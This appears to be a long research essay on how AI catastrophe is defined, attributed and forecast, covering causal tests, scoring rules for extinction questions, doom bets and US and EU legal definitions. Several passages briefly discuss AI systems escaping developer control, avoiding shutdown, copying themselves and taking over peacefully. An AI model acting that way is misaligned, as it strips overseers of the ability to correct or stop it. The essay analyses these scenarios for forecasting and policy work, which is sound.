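Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) uses a test that avoids this problem. It accepts climate change as a cause if it is an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The idea is easier to follow in symbols. Say that a catastrophe happens whenever

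(A and B) or C

where A is the model's help, B is the attackers' own work and C is the second group's virus. A is insufficient, because it needs B. A and B together are sufficient, and A is a necessary part of that pair. The pair is unnecessary, because C would also do it. So A is a cause even if C happens too.

Good Judgment Open's wording also describes climate change as a "necessary" cause of extinction, which is stricter. In the example, A is necessary for one route to catastrophe but not for the catastrophe itself. The inconsistency didn't affect forecasters' scores, since the site never scored the question and later voided it.

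The INUS test is weak mainly because it counts almost everything as a cause. The electricity in the attackers' laboratory was also a necessary part of a sufficient cause. The legal phrase "materially contribute" is nearly as broad, since AI need not be the main cause, but it at least excludes trivial contributions. It appears in California's SB 53, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list among recent laws that address loss of control over AI. British judges set a low bar for this in 1956 when they held an employer liable for a steelworker's lung disease. Much of the dust that caused it came from a source that wasn't the employer's fault, but the rest had made more than a trivial contribution. Californian courts are free to read the phrase differently.

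An even broader definition would attribute a catastrophe to AI whenever people could have avoided it by developing or governing AI differently. This would include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if someone had built one.

### Three cases, six tests

The table ignores the number of deaths that each question requires. For California, it considers only the causal phrase and the single-incident rule.

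| Test | Aided pandemic | False alarm | Dosing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principally due to AI (Metaculus) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Primary cause or fault (Carlini) | No | Probably no | Yes, unless doctors approve each dose |
| Would not have happened without AI (Manifold) | No, AI only assisted | Probably yes, if the system is advanced enough | No, the deaths are separate events |
| But for AI involvement in the past year (2022 tournament) | Yes, if the help was recent | Yes | Yes |
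| Necessary part of a sufficient cause (Good Judgment Open) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Materially contributed (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not in a single incident |

Whether AI caused the false alarm depends partly on what counts as AI. The Manifold market excludes ordinary software bugs and simple, narrow systems such as speech recognition, so a program that only looks for missile launches in satellite images might not qualify.

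The tests differ most on the pandemic, which makes some forecasts hard to compare. When Kauk asked language models for the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe, one of the four options was malicious use, with AI-assisted bioterrorism among its examples. A model could therefore include the pandemic in its estimate, while a forecaster using Carlini's test should leave it out.

Early warning signs need a causal test too. McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate how much nearer-term questions would reveal about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The most informative of the leading questions was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would respond ineffectively. On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to remove about 6% of their uncertainty, but it can't do so if they disagree about which deaths AI caused.

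### One incident or thousands

The Manifold market on $1 billion of losses covers a single event and excludes cumulative damage. Each death counts as $10 million, so 100 deaths meet the threshold. If each patient in the dosing case is a separate event, each event causes at most one death, or 1% of the threshold, however many patients die. Yet the market's examples include a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves, and those deaths would probably be spread over months.

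If self-driving cars become common, Carlini's question adds together all the deaths for which they are at fault within three days. Under that rule, the dosing error would count as about 9,000 deaths. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* has a threshold of a million deaths and combines incidents within 365 days, even if different AI systems caused them. The dosing error kills about 1.1 million people a year, enough to pass the threshold. However, that market excludes incidents whose operators knew about the risks and ignored them, so the deaths would not count if hospital managers had seen a warning and done nothing.

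The California law also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. The developer's lawyers could argue that each patient's death was a separate incident, with one death each. The families' lawyers could argue that the release of the faulty software was a single incident that caused all 5.5 million deaths.

Single-incident rules keep a technology that saves lives overall from being classed as a catastrophe. Roughly 1.2 million people die on the roads each year. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and halved that number, about 600,000 people would still die each year, or nearly 5,000 every three days. Under Carlini's question, all the at-fault deaths among them could count as harm done by AI, even though the switch had saved 600,000 lives a year. But single-incident rules also leave out the dosing error. A better rule would group deaths by the defect that caused them and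 count only those above the number expected without the AI system.

### Why AI's share of the risk varies

The choice of causal test can also change forecasts. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert attributed 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued in their written rationales that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share disagreed and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

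The two camps could disagree about AI's share without disagreeing about what will happen. Imagine that both expect a 15% chance of catastrophe by 2100, made up of three equal parts:

- a 5% chance that AI causes one on its own;
- a 5% chance that people cause one with AI's help, or because of an AI's mistake;
- a 5% chance of one in which AI plays no real part.

Forecasters attribute a third of the risk to AI if they count only the first part, and two thirds if they also count the second. The institute's summary could support either reading, since it describes the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another.

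The gap between 30% and 67%, though, at least partly reflects the different futures experts were asked about, one with slow AI progress and one with rapid progress. If rapid progress had mainly led experts to relabel other dangers as AI's, the remaining risk from non-AI causes should have shrunk, but it seems not to have. With rapid progress, the medians of 10% for AI and 15% for all causes leave about 5%. With slow progress, the medians of 2% for AI and about 30% for AI's share imply a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5%. Combining medians this way is rough, but it suggests that experts were adding new AI risk to a fairly constant risk from other causes.

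Wording may explain more of the disagreement between experts who picture the same future. Researchers could test this with surveys that ask about each of AI's possible roles separately. Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar when they divided AI-caused extinction into intentional, unintentional and misuse, with wording meant to keep the options from overlapping. The aided pandemic would count as misuse and the false alarm as unintentional, and readers could add up the estimates for the categories they attribute to AI.

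### Who would decide

The easiest option is to rely on what people generally believe. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to" an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and Metaculus resolved the question as "no" on 15 January 2025, about two weeks after the question closed. A resolver can work that fast by reading the news, but early reports may blame the wrong culprit.

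In the pandemic case, the most important evidence is the model's answers to the attackers. A company may have kept the conversations if the attackers used its servers, but if they ran a downloaded model on their own laptop, the only record might have been lost when they destroyed it.

**Expert panels** can apply any of the tests, including the counterfactual ones. To estimate what the attackers could have done alone, a panel could give people of similar skill a harmless version of the same task, with and without the model. The panel would need access to the model, members who don't depend on its developer, and a way to replace members who had died. One question from McCaslin and colleagues depends on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of advanced AI exists, and a panel takes over if he is unavailable. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100,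 what will experts believe* calls for a poll in 2100 whose experts could include superintelligences, which might not be impartial about harm done by AI.

Courts can force companies to hand over documents and make witnesses answer questions under oath. But courts need a defendant within their jurisdiction, surviving records and often several years. Even then, a court decides whether a particular defendant is liable, and it may not have to decide whether AI was the principal cause. If the parties settle, the court may make no finding at all.

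**Official inquiries** can examine every cause of a disaster, but they need a government willing to publish unwelcome findings. The Manifold market *AI safety activist causes significant AI catastrophe to slow capabilities development?* accepts either a finding from a parliamentary inquiry or official commission, or a confession supported by forensic evidence and confirmed by at least three reputable news outlets. The market's rules allow up to 12 months for evidence, which could be too short, since the 9/11 Commission published its report almost three years after the attacks.

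The false alarm would be especially hard to investigate, because the government that launched the missiles would probably control the evidence. One question in *Conditional Trees* relies on a current or former official saying that an AI system built or contracted by their government caused a nuclear incident. It is easy to check whether an official said this, but one who had advised the president to launch would have a reason to blame the software.

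**Incident databases** suit scattered harm because they can bring together cases that look unrelated, but somebody has to notice and report each case. If 30,000 hospitals used the faulty dosing system, each would lose about one extra patient every ten days, too few for most doctors to see a pattern. Hospitals would have to record which version of the software set each dose, so that analysts could compare death rates between hospitals that used the system and hospitals that didn't. If every hospital used the same system, the analysts would have to compare current deaths with those from before its introduction, and allow for everything else that had changed since.

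## Scoring forecasts of events that nobody may survive to judge

Forecasting tournaments encourage careful forecasts by scoring them against what happened. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores or collect the prizes. A question about extinction can therefore give people a reason to answer dishonestly, even if it defines the event clearly, uses a sensible causal test and has an impartial panel.

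### How a proper scoring rule works

The best-known score for forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. Their expected score, or loss, is

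p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which multiplies out to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can do nothing about p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other part, (q − p)², is zero if they report what they believe and positive if they report anything else. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honesty is the best strategy in this way.

Now suppose the question is whether humanity will go extinct, and the organisers can only score people if it survives. The term p(1 − q)² covers the case in which everyone is dead, so it drops out and leaves

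(1 − p)q²

The expected loss is smallest at q = 0, whatever p is. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% has an expected loss of 0.009 if they report 10%, and of zero if they report zero.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives a business version of the problem. A manager asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser expects to earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe the chance is.

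Organisers can leave some forecasts unscored without weakening the incentive to be honest, as long as they choose them at random. If they score one forecast in ten, both terms of the formula shrink by the same factor, so honesty is still the best strategy. The survival problem arises because whether a forecast is scored depends on the outcome.

Disasters that leave survivors are an intermediate case. If the scoring system has a chance s of outlasting the event, a forecaster who believes the risk is p gets the best expected score by reporting sp/(sp + 1 − p). For a believed risk of 20%, that is about 18% if s is 90%, and 11% if s is 50%. Forecasts of the death of 10% of humanity may therefore be only slightly too low, as long as the organisers' records and money are likely to survive. Defining extinction as a population below 5,000 doesn't help much, because so few survivors are unlikely to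 run the scoring system or pay out prizes.

Even if someone were sure to survive to judge the forecast, the Brier score would give forecasters little reason to estimate small risks carefully. A forecaster who believes a risk is 1% but reports zero adds only 0.0001 to their expected loss.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus users noticed years ago that scoring gives forecasters a reason to understate the risk of extinction. On jzima's question about human extinction before 2100, where the forecast was 1% in October 2025, one commenter wrote that the optimal strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability, since the forecaster would get the most points if humanity survived and nobody would care if it didn't. The commenter called this pseudo-humorous, but some other active users suspected that people were really doing it.

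Many people seem unlikely to cheat on a question with a deadline in 2100. Another user estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a given forecaster will be alive and still care, and that Metaculus will still exist. That makes the rewards for both cheating and careful research negligible. Cheating isn't needed to explain the 1% either, since the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave the same figure. Questions about extinction by 2030 are more exposed to cheating, because most forecasters expect to be around to see their points.

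Metaculus also asks when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300. The median answer of 71 forecasters was February 2046, but none of them could be scored for an accurate answer because everyone would be dead.

Betting real money doesn't solve the problem. The buyer of a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 can never collect, so nobody motivated by profit should pay anything for it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests this is probably a large part of why the big exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, don't offer such contracts.

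The post also shows that contracts on other events can go wrong. Traders only care about the futures in which they live to be paid, so the break-even price of a contract on event E is the probability of E *given survival*. If X is extinction before the contract pays out, that price is

P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

If an international AI treaty has a 40% chance of being signed, and the risk of extinction is 10% overall but only 2% with a treaty, a contract on the treaty is worth about 44 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will overestimate the chance of a treaty. The effect is tiny for most existing contracts because they expire within a year or so. In the post's example, the price of a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 rises from 9 cents to about 9.3.

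The distortion also disappears if the contract pays out before anyone dies. A market on whether AI will seize control could in principle settle while people could still use the money, but the exchange would have to keep operating after the AI took over.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets for places in disaster shelters. A place is valuable if the disaster happens, so the ticket's price should rise with the risk. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects that people who bet on such a risk still make money only if the disaster happens. If the risk is 1% a year, even a trader who judged it perfectly would wait a century on average to profit. Ticket prices also can't reflect the risk of a disaster that no shelter would survive.

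### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he probably could not collect the money.

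Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 now and expects to repay (1 − p) × $200, where p is the probability that AI ends the world in time. The two are equal when p is 50%. But people usually value money now more than money in 13 years, even if they expect to be alive. If Yudkowsky discounts later money at a yearly rate r, on top of inflation, the break-even point is

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even probability |
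|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

So the bet could suit someone who thinks doom is more likely than not, or someone who just wants $100 now. It is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs, because if he had invested the $100 instead, the investment would also be worthless after the end of the world. Whatever he thinks of the risk, the bet beats investing as long as real interest rates stay below 5.5%, and Caplan described it as primarily a bet that rates would stay that low.

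The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. This is a good objection, because a pessimist who could borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would get better terms than the bet offered. Yudkowsky also said that he was mostly joking about exploiting Caplan's record of winning every public bet, and that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030.

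*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date. The real interest rate is about 19% a year or more, which is harder to explain as ordinary borrowing. Colbourn had made a similar bet for €10,000 in 2024 and said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk. The odds of a bet made for publicity are a poor guide to the probability the bettor assigns to catastrophe, even if the bettor is sincere.

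Small probabilities are even harder to measure this way. In a bet that breaks even at a 10% risk, the optimist pays $100 now and gets back about $111 after 13 years. The extra $11 comes to 0.8% a year, so a slight disagreement about interest rates would matter more than the disagreement about AI.

The pessimist also might not repay the optimist. One commenter told Caplan that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness is tied to his beliefs, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for 2030. The optimist could demand that the pessimist lock up the repayment in advance, but then the pessimist would have less money to spend before the end rather than more.

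### Predicting other forecasters

Organisers can pay people much sooner if they score forecasts against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong track records, dividing them into separate groups, and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to look hard for the right answer should do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people can converge on without talking to each other.

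But people can converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, all three outcomes are stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The first two are no longer stable if everybody knows that at least one person will do the serious modelling, and expects all careful forecasters to reach the same answer.

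To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, and the researchers could check all the answers within a month. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

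| Group | Median forecasts | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two incentives worked about equally well for participants' central estimates. Reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse when the comparison also included the high and low ends of their forecasts.

This is encouraging, though the test was easier than the real task. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they could reasonably expect to know more than they did, rather than a group like their own. The superforecasters also had prizes for matching reality, which tied their forecasts to actual outcomes, whereas on human extinction both groups would be guessing each other's answers.

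That makes it easier for the method to reward consensus over truth. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. The prize is largest for reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues assume that people also care about being right, so the best report is a weighted average of the two numbers, or 5.5% with equal weights. Their model avoids the conflict by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased and that each person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about what others will report. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, where forecasters know that whole groups disagree.

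Private information causes a similar conflict. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that in a team of 50, each with a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But anyone who found it would also have to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

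Other methods ask people for their own answer as well as a prediction of everyone else's. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the truth and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. In a 2014 experiment, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. In many tests of the best-known mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers didn't explain how it worked and only told participants that honest answers would earn the most. That promise made people more honest, but it may not be true, and it would stop working if people found out it was false.

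### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would say, alongside their own forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports how this skill related to their estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Accuracy at predicting others | Superforecasters | Experts |
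|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Worst fifth | 7% | 32% |

The paper takes this to suggest that those who best understood their opponents' arguments plausibly chose lower risks. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. A forecaster who puts extinction at 30%, and assumes many others would say something similar, will do very badly at predicting the answers of a group whose median is 1%. The same assumption would barely hurt a forecaster who believes 1%. This tendency can't easily explain why the best experts were so far below the expert median of 6%, but it is a reason not to treat skill at predicting opinions as skill at predicting extinction.

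### Asking later experts

Forecasters could also predict what better-informed people will conclude later. One Manifold market relies on a poll in 2100 that will ask experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market price was 38%, with only a handful of traders. Commenters expected enormous hindsight bias, because the poll can only take place if humanity survives.

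Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* tries to correct for survivorship bias. A panel in 2100 will describe humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The average chance of survival is α/(α + β). The market's creator will subtract one from the panel's α, because the panel will have seen one success that forecasters in 2024 had not. If the panel chose α = 5 and β = 1, this would raise the estimated risk of not surviving from 17% to 20%.

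This works if survival is all that the panel has learned, but by 2100 it should know much more. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control, with a 2% risk of extinction, or hard to control, with a 50% risk. The right estimate today is 26%. Survivors would have about a 66% chance of being in the easy world. If they have worked out which world they are in, they will answer 2% or 50%, and a forecaster who predicts their answer should say 18%. Subtracting one from α barely changes this estimate, because a panel that is sure of its answer would choose very large values of α and β.

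A shorter wait would reduce the problem. Forecasters could predict what a panel will say in five years about the risk by 2100, and that panel could predict what the next one will say. Everyone would receive a score within five years, but the scores would be based only on later opinions and not on what happened, so a shared mistake could pass from one panel to the next.

### The correction of November 2025

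Predictions about opinions are also easy to misreport. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and said that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the survey question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute had reported the experts' predictions of vote shares as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

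The two can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%

which is more than twice the expert's own probability. With a less trusting view of the panel, the error could go the other way. The right answer even depends on the scoring. The institute used squared error, which rewards predicting the average, 21.5%. If it had used the plain distance between forecast and result, the expert should have answered 15%, the share in the likelier case.

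The institute corrected the report that month to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will pick the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred, whereas anyone can count votes. It also said the error did not greatly affect its main findings. Both points are reasonable, but readers still can't tell from the new wording how likely the experts think the rapid scenario is. The question ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability. Critics suggested asking for both the probability and the expected vote share, so that readers could see what the experts believe and the institute could still score their forecasts.

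The mistake matters for estimates of catastrophe because the 2026 panel estimated the risk separately for rapid and slow progress. Combining those estimates requires the probability of each scenario, and 23% looks like one of those probabilities.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Proxy questions avoid the problem that nobody may survive to score the forecast, but their answers may provide little evidence about the catastrophe. Forecasters can estimate how informative a proxy question is by stating in advance how each possible answer would change their forecast of the catastrophe.

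Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. A certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they would raise it to 29.7%. These numbers fit together, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

They have to average to today's estimate. A person who expected to become more worried whatever happened should be more worried already.

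The *value of information* measures how much an answer is expected to change someone's belief, and the Brier score is one way to calculate it. This person's expected loss today is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.188. Learning the answer is expected to reduce it to 0.2 × (0.062 × 0.938) + 0.8 × (0.297 × 0.703), or about 0.179. The question therefore removes about 5% of the expected loss, while an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that at least half the participants in each camp had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as such an oracle.

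The researchers also measured how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a skeptic's forecast and a concerned participant's, since a question can inform one person without settling an argument. One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more after such a finding, and the concerned group would worry less if there were none by then. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

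That is a small gain from nearly the best question anyone could find in eight weeks, partly because the two camps were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were of little use to either group. Each camp also found it highly informative to know whether its own peers would change their minds.

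*Conditional trees* link several such questions. Each branch depends on the answers before it. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and build this tree:

1. There is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI escapes its developer's control. If none does, the risk falls to 3.65%.
2. If one does, there is a 60% chance that governments respond effectively by 2035, which would leave a risk of 4%.
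3. If they don't, the risk is 20%.

An escape would raise the risk to 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%, and the average across the whole tree is 5%. In 2030, organisers can score the 20% forecast of an escape. If an AI has escaped, they can score the 60% forecast of a successful response in 2035. But they can score only the branches that occur, and they can never properly score the step from a failed response to extinction, where skeptics and concerned forecasters may disagree most.

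### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared those answers with the forecasts and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

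| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger on at least two of those questions. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would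 change or one that continued existing trends.

The results give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk, because experts in 2026 thought rapid progress made an AI catastrophe much more likely, but they don't prove that the earlier estimates were too low. The four AI results are closely related, so they are more like one large surprise than four independent ones. The speed of progress is also only part of the disagreement. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, but not about whether it would destroy humanity.

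The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had given higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the results don't show whether people who worry about extinction are better forecasters than people who dismiss it. They also don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little change would do well on those questions whether or not they were right about extinction.

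The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, a modest difference given that the experts' probability was nine times as high.

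## Definitions of catastrophe in law and company policy

A law against catastrophe is useful only if it changes what companies do beforehand, whereas a forecaster can wait until 2030 or 2100 to learn who was right. Legislators therefore have to define both the harm and when a risk of that harm creates a duty. Three American states have done so in almost identical words.

### One definition in three states

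California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

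All three laws cover "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to either of these harms:

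- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, including intangible property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
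3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government. They also exclude risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California and New York add that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. Without that rule, a failed product launch that cut the value of a trillion-dollar company's shares by 1% could count as $10 billion of damage.

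Developers don't have to plan for dangers that nobody could have anticipated, because the laws cover only "foreseeable" risks, and the word "material" excludes far-fetched ones. But none of the laws sets a minimum probability for a "material" risk. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would presumably qualify. Lawyers could argue either way about a one-in-10,000 chance of killing 800 million people, even though that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

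The exclusion for public information is more carefully drafted. It applies only if the information is also available from a source "other than a foundation model", the legal term for a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook in its defence but not a rival's chatbot, which prevents companies from excusing their own models by citing each other's.

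Most forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, which is 16 million times the legal threshold of 50 casualties. A low threshold makes sense for a law, because companies have more evidence about smaller disasters and because a plan that covers every disaster above the threshold has to cover those that kill tens of millions. But a forecaster and a lawyer who both refer to "catastrophic risk from AI" may mean disasters of very different sizes.

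### Accidents and lock-in

The list of what the model must do narrows the legal definition far more than the numerical thresholds do. In all three hypothetical cases used earlier to compare causal tests, AI materially contributes to millions of deaths, but probably only one case meets the legal definition of catastrophe.

| Case | Does the model do anything on the list? | Other obstacle |
|---|---|---|
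| Aided pandemic | Yes, it helps design a biological weapon | Excluded if the same information was already public |
| False alarm that starts a nuclear war | Probably not, since it neither attacks nor escapes | A launch ordered by the president may be lawful federal activity |
| Dosing error in hospitals | Probably not, since a mistake is not usually murder or assault | Each death may be a separate incident |

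Murder and assault normally require a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear how a court would look for one in software. If judges considered only the result, the dosing error might qualify. The California legislature's findings mention "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but an unintended error by a model that stays under control doesn't easily fit the definition.

The definition does not cover lock-in. It includes evading human control only as a way of causing casualties or damage, so an AI that escaped and ruled the world would not create a catastrophic risk under the definition if it hurt few people and took little property. The police state from the earlier draft question would also fall outside the definition if its rulers kept firm control of their surveillance systems and robot soldiers, because the models would be doing what their users wanted. The exclusion for lawful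 federal activity would apply too if those rulers were the federal government and had changed the law first.

Legislators can reasonably reply that most violent takeovers would cross a threshold of 50 casualties very early. An AI that stole $2 billion to fund a takeover would also meet the definition, though because of the theft rather than the takeover. This reply doesn't work for a peaceful takeover like the one Ryan Greenblatt describes, in which AIs gain legal rights, respect most property and end up with nearly all the power.

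The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to covering lock-in because it has no minimum number of casualties. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control includes people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, even if nobody dies.

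The Act sets a much lower threshold for a "serious incident", which it defines separately. An incident qualifies if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to even one death, or to serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies, as does a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The dosing error would therefore qualify with its first victim, though someone would have to notice it.

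This wording lets European regulators act on many more outcomes than American regulators can, but companies get less warning of what will count. "Harm to society as a whole" would fail the clairvoyance test, and the definition doesn't distinguish a permanent loss of control from a temporary one.

### Twenty million dollars a casualty

The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 50 casualties imply a value of $20 million per casualty. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules. The states' casualty count also includes serious injuries, so their damage threshold is fairly high relative to their casualty threshold.

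The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel answered a question with the same number of deaths but a damage threshold of $100 billion, a hundred times higher. That difference, along with the states' list of what a model must do, can produce opposite answers about the same event:

| Event | Meets the states' definition? | Meets the panel's? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI carries out a cyberattack alone, with $5 billion in damage and no casualties | Yes | No |
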